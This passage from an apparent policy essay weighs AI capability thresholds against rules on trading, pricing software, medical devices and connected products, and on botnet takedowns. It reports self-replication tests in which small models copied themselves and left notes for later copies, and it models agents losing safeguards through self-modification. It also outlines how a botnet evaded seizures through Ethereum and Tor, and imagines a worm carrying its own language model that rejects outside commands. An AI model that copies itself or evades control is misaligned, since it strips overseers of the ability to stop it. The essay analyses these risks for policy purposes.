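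The refusal result doesn't undermine the skill measurements behind thresholds, because companies like OpenAI measure dangerous skill in a version of the model that hardly refuses at all. It does make the check on the safeguards out of date, since refusals were part of the reason for allowing the release. Skill can also change, as it did when small models in Anthropic's experiments left notes for later copies.

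A small risk per change also adds up. Suppose each change an agent makes to itself has a 1% chance of removing an important safeguard, independently of the others, and that nothing restores it. After n changes, the chance that the agent has lost at least one is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 10% after 10 changes, 50% after 69 and 87% after 200. An agent that updates its memory after every task could get there in a week. The 1% is invented, and the study doesn't supply a real figure, but repeated checks during use would clearly be worth more for such an agent than a longer test before release.

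### The case for thresholds

Capability thresholds are meant for severe and new risks, and their supporters don't claim they cover everything. Google DeepMind (2025) describes its framework as addressing risks in proportion to their severity. Expert testers are scarce, and a rule covering every program that could cause $1 billion in damage would include order routers, accounting software and flight controls. Those programs already have other rules and regulators, and AI companies know little about certifying aircraft or when to halt a stock market.

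A threshold also works only if developers follow it. Slammer's author would not have submitted the worm for testing, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic publish their policies, employ people to carry them out and can delay a release. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later led Anthropic's rewrite, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one aim was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, because a policy that forbids a model without them gives everyone a deadline. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses doubt that version 2 creates this urgency, since it doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. That is a reason to write stricter thresholds rather than abandon them.

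The most important argument on this subject is that tests of frontier models give early warning about small models. If small models keep trailing the frontier by a year or less, a company's tests of its best model today forecast what anyone will be able to run next year. Palisade's results fit this. Claude Opus models passed a 33% success rate on its copying task between May 2025 and February 2026, and a 27-billion-parameter model reached that rate by May 2026. Testing every Claude release on that task would have given between three months and a year of warning.

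However, early warning requires somebody to keep testing for replication, and the companies have dropped their thresholds for that ability. Researchers at Palisade, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have measured it anyway, but no company has to act on their results. The warning is also useful only if people outside the company that receives it act on it. Anthropic can add safeguards to Claude but not to a Qwen model, so the months of notice mainly help the people who patch software, run networks and look after household devices.

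## Rules triggered by use, speed or connection

Other laws already cover many of the weak programs that capability thresholds miss. Whether these laws apply depends on what software does, how fast it acts or what it connects to, and most apply equally to a ten-line script and a frontier model.

| Rule | Trigger | Who must act | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US market-wide trading halt | A 7% fall in the S&P 500 in one day | Exchanges | In force |
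| US market-access rule | Direct access to an exchange | Brokers | In force |
| EU duty to be able to cancel all orders | Trading by algorithm | Trading firms | In force |
| California's AB 325 | A shared pricing method, plus conspiracy or coercion | Users and suppliers of the method | In force |
| EU AI Act, rules on continued learning | Use in a "high-risk" field | Developers | From December 2027 |
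| US approval of planned changes | AI software in a medical device | Manufacturers | In force, but optional |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Sale of a connected product | Mainly manufacturers | Reporting duties in force, most others from December 2027 |

### Whether trading halts calm a market

US exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987. Today a 7% fall pauses all share trading for 15 minutes, which interrupts any chain of sales and gives buyers time to return.

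The main objection is that investors can see a halt coming. Those who fear being stuck with falling shares have a reason to sell before trading stops, and their sales bring the halt closer. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this "magnet effect" mathematically. In the model, volatility and trading rise sharply as the market nears the limit, which makes a halt more likely. The paper's market data support the prediction.

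Fear of a trading halt could cause the fall that triggers it. In an invented example, prices first fall by 1% and the loop gain is 0.8, meaning that each fall causes another 0.8 times as large. Without a halt rule, the total fall would be 5%. If fear of a halt raises the gain to 0.9, prices head for a 10% fall and trading stops at 7%.

Evidence from actual halts is mixed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* examines the four US halts of March 2020 using detailed trading records. Prices were more volatile immediately after trading resumed, and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. But trading volume rose, and buyers returned to the shares that had fallen most, so the paper concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market.

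China had a much worse experience with a new rule in January 2016, which paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after 7%. The market hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when trading lasted less than half an hour. The authorities then suspended the rule. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts increased volatility and delayed the market's adjustment to new information.

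The different designs probably explain part of the contrast. After the first pause in China, a further fall of about two percentage points would halt trading until the next day, so investors had a strong reason to sell at once. In the United States, the second pause comes only at 13%. The pause that ended the 2010 futures crash gives traders even less reason to rush, because it lasts only five seconds. Short pauses and widely spaced limits therefore look safer, although this evidence comes from only a few days of trading.

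### Controls inside trading firms

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) proposed the US market-access rule in January, before that year's crash. The SEC was concerned about faster, automated trading and about brokers who let customers trade on exchanges through the brokers' access.

The rule requires a broker to block orders that fail certain checks, limit who can use its trading systems and send staff immediate reports of completed trades. The broker must control these checks itself. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, still finds firms that do not fully comply. Its *Market Access Rule* describes some that let an exchange set their financial limits and others that kept no proper record of their annual review.

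The rule already applied to Knight Capital in 2012, but the regulator could only penalise the firm after its accident, which shows the rule's main weakness. The $12 million penalty was small beside Knight's loss of more than $460 million, so fear of a similar accident probably does more than the fine to make brokers careful about their own money.

EU law adds a requirement that firms trading by algorithm be able to cancel any or all of their outstanding orders immediately, on every exchange they use. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, the UK's copy of the regulation, also requires a firm to know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. Exchanges must limit how many orders each member sends per second and be able to cancel a member's orders themselves.

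Cancelling orders would not have been enough at Knight. Its software was completing about 1,500 trades a second, so most of the damage came from shares it had already bought or sold, and the faulty server would have kept sending new orders. Knowing which program was responsible would have helped more. According to the SEC's order against the firm, Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to run the old, faulty function too.

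### Competition rules for pricing software

The best-known case about pricing software concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose product recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave it confidential data and that its software used the data to align their rents. The two sides settled in November 2025. RealPage does not have to pay damages or admit wrongdoing, but Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025) reports that the company accepted an outside monitor for three years.

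Under the settlement, RealPage's software may not use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent, but the company may train its models on such data once the data is at least a year old. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, RealPage also may not survey landlords for confidential information or help them discuss pricing strategy.

In March 2026 a federal judge approved a separate settlement with Greystar, a large landlord, and in July a judge entered a final judgment for LivCor, another large landlord. RealPage's own settlement received approval in May. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) calls that approval final in its headline but preliminary in the summary below.

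Taft's *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, a law firm's commentary, advises landlords that they can mostly carry on as before. Critics quoted by Common Dreams object that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing. The research on learning programs supports their concern. A ban on confidential data would have made no difference in two of the cases studied, because the Q-learning programs in the 2020 experiment used only the prices both sellers had charged, and German petrol stations must publish their prices.

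California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers public as well as nonpublic data. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to recommend or influence a price. Even a spreadsheet could qualify. The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and forbids coercing anyone to adopt the prices the algorithm recommends.

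Morgan Lewis' *California’s Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) describes the coercion rule as a new basis for liability. The law also makes it easier for conspiracy claims to survive a court's first review. But as Mondaq points out, a violation still requires a conspiracy or coercion, so the law may forbid little that was legal before.

Neither the settlement nor the law clearly covers two sellers whose separate programs learn to keep prices high, because the sellers share no algorithm and have made no agreement. It is also too early to tell whether either has lowered any prices.

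### Approving software that will change

The EU AI Act has two provisions on software that changes after its release. Both apply to high-risk systems, which include software for hiring and for judging creditworthiness.

The first provision requires developers to reduce the risk of biased outputs returning as inputs. A hiring program that learns from the staff it helped to choose, for example, may increasingly favour the same kind of applicant. The second requires developers to repeat the assessment that a high-risk system must pass before sale if they substantially change the system, unless they specified and documented that change in the original assessment.

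These provisions are still untested. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them. According to Leaseurope, a European leasing industry body, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products. Even then, the provisions won't cover most trading programs or pricing bots, because share trading and ordinary retail pricing aren't on the high-risk list.

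The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves planned changes to medical software. A manufacturer can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what the effects might be. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application each time, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the latest version of the guidance.

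Testing each change could greatly reduce the risk that builds up over successive changes. In the earlier example, a 1% risk per change gave a 50% chance of losing a safeguard within 69 changes. If tests caught nine out of ten harmful changes, that chance would fall to about 7%. The guidance does not show how many harmful changes real tests would catch.

A plan like this works only if the manufacturer can describe the changes in advance. It is reasonable to expect that for a program that reads scans and periodically learns from new ones, but it would be much harder for an agent that writes its own tools in response to whatever it encounters.

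### Security duties for connected devices

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers almost any hardware or software that connects to a network or another device. Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026) says most of the Act's duties, including security assessments of new products, apply from 11 December 2027. Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

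Freshfields' *Cyber Resilience Act reporting obligations take effect on 11 September 2026* (2026) notes that the reporting duties also cover products already on the market. This could help against worms, which often attack old devices, if the reports lead to faster patches.

After less than three months, there is little evidence of how well this works, and many companies may not be complying. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the law. Greenbone sells security products, so it benefits when companies worry, but the survey came from two open-source software organisations.

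Reporting also depends on an honest manufacturer. In November 2026, Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* concluded that Videostrong, a Chinese manufacturer, had deliberately built a backdoor into Android television boxes and sold criminals access to them. The backdoor had added more than 1.3 million boxes to a botnet, a network of hijacked devices under one operator's control. Criminals used the boxes to commit advertising fraud and to route other people's internet traffic through the box owners' home connections.

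Google stopped working with Videostrong and took legal action to seize the domains and servers that controlled the boxes. It expects that cutting off the other criminals' servers will free at least 10 million more devices from their control. But disconnecting a box from its operator doesn't remove the backdoor. *Preloaded backdoors and residential proxies on home Android TV boxes* (2026), a community news article, reports that as of 8 November Google had published no steps for removing it from boxes already sold.

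Shops may be easier to regulate than a manufacturer abroad. Krebs on Security's *Is Your Android TV Streaming Box Part of a Botnet?* (2025) found suspect streaming boxes on sale through Best Buy and Walmart in the United States. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require importers and retailers in the EU to make basic checks on the products they sell, so a regulator could act against those companies if the manufacturer ignored it.

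### When nobody is within reach

A broker, a landlord or a manufacturer can comply with an order, but a self-spreading program may have an anonymous author and run on computers whose owners have never heard of it. Authorities then have to find something to seize, usually the servers that send the program its instructions. Kimwolf is a botnet made up mostly of television boxes, and its makers can work around such seizures.

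| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Defenders take down Kimwolf's command domains twice |
| January 2026 | A security company, Synthient, publishes the flaw that Kimwolf uses to spread |
| February | A rebuilt version starts operating |
| 19 March | The United States, Canada and Germany act against Kimwolf and three other botnets |
| May | Police arrest a Canadian man accused of running Kimwolf |
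| August | Unit 42 describes the rebuilt version, which is still running |

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) says that the four botnets targeted in the March operation had hijacked more than three million devices. Their operators used the botnets for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or network with traffic until it stops working.

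A new version of Kimwolf had been running for a month before the March operation. Older versions looked up their command server through an ordinary web domain, which a court can order a company to hand over. According to CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say*, the new version finds the address in a record on the Ethereum blockchain. The blockchain is copied across thousands of computers, so no single company can remove the record. If that fails, the new version tries a server hidden by the anonymity network Tor. It is unclear whether the original developers or somebody else made it.

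Krebs on Security (2026) reports that publishing the flaw Kimwolf used to spread slowed the botnet somewhat, but other botnets soon copied its method and competed for the same devices. Arresting one botnet's operator still leaves vulnerable television boxes exposed to other botnets.

### How quickly illegal networks return

The most careful measurement is in *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025), which covers websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, some of which use botnets. In December 2022, police seized the domains of 48 of the largest sites, about half of those operating. The paper combines several sets of attack records with data on visits to the seized sites. More than half of the sites returned, in a median of one day. After a second wave of seizures in May 2023, all of them returned, in a median of two days.

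The seizures still had some effect. The returning sites attracted 80–90% fewer visitors, and the first wave of seizures reduced attacks worldwide by 20–40% for about six weeks at most. The second wave had little effect on the number of attacks. Some operators left the business, which a count of attacks would not show.

The effects of prevention have sometimes lasted longer. From December 2017 to June 2018, British police spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning people that such attacks are illegal. Attacks on UK targets stopped increasing for six months, while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped.

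The growth equation helps to explain why a single clean-up gains so little time. If a share r of the infected devices remains, a botnet that spreads by itself needs

log₂(1/r)

doublings to regain its old size. Removing 90% of the devices costs it 3.3 doublings, or about ten days if it doubles every three days. Removing 99% costs it 6.6 doublings, or about 20 days. The extra effort gains only ten more days, unless somebody also fixes the flaw or keeps cleaning devices. A botnet that survives on unpatched television boxes can therefore recover from even a very successful raid.

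Other cases fit this pattern, though not all of these networks spread by themselves. BADBOX, a backdoor on cheap Android devices, was on at least 74,000 of them in 2023, and its successor reached more than 10 million in 2025. The security company HUMAN disrupted a third version in November 2026. Zorz (2026) reports in *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet* that the third version's operators reused parts of both earlier versions.

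Authorities can sometimes clean infected devices themselves. In 2024 a US court allowed the FBI to delete malicious files from home routers infected with Moobot malware and to block remote access to the routers. But more than two years later, Lake (2026) found a server with Moobot's source code and records of recent attacks (*Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity*).

A worm that carried its own language model could be even harder to remove. The FBI used the Moobot malware to reach the infected routers, but a worm's author could design the worm to reject outside commands, as Conficker did. If the worm also needed no command server, authorities would have no domain to seize. Stopping it would then be left to network operators, who can block its traffic, and device owners, who can patch or replace their equipment.

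### Who neglects weak autonomous software

Regulators generally pay attention to low-capability adaptive systems. They had rules for automated trading years before any AI company published a safety framework, and they now regulate shared pricing software, medical programs that change and insecure devices. The March operation against botnets involved three countries and about 20 technology companies. In July the FBI and Google took down another network that routed traffic through hijacked devices (Poireault, 2026, *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*).

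The charge is fairer against AI-safety policy, whose thresholds mostly exclude weak software. Leaving that software to other rules is often sensible, but neither set of rules covers it when each depends on something the software lacks.

A small open-weight model that can copy itself is too weak to meet most capability thresholds. Device-security law covers the products it might infect, and police usually act after criminals have used it. None of the rules in the table at the start of this section requires anyone to test such a model for self-copying before its release. "Neglected" is accurate for this part of the class, even though the authorities who would handle an outbreak are already busy with simpler botnets.
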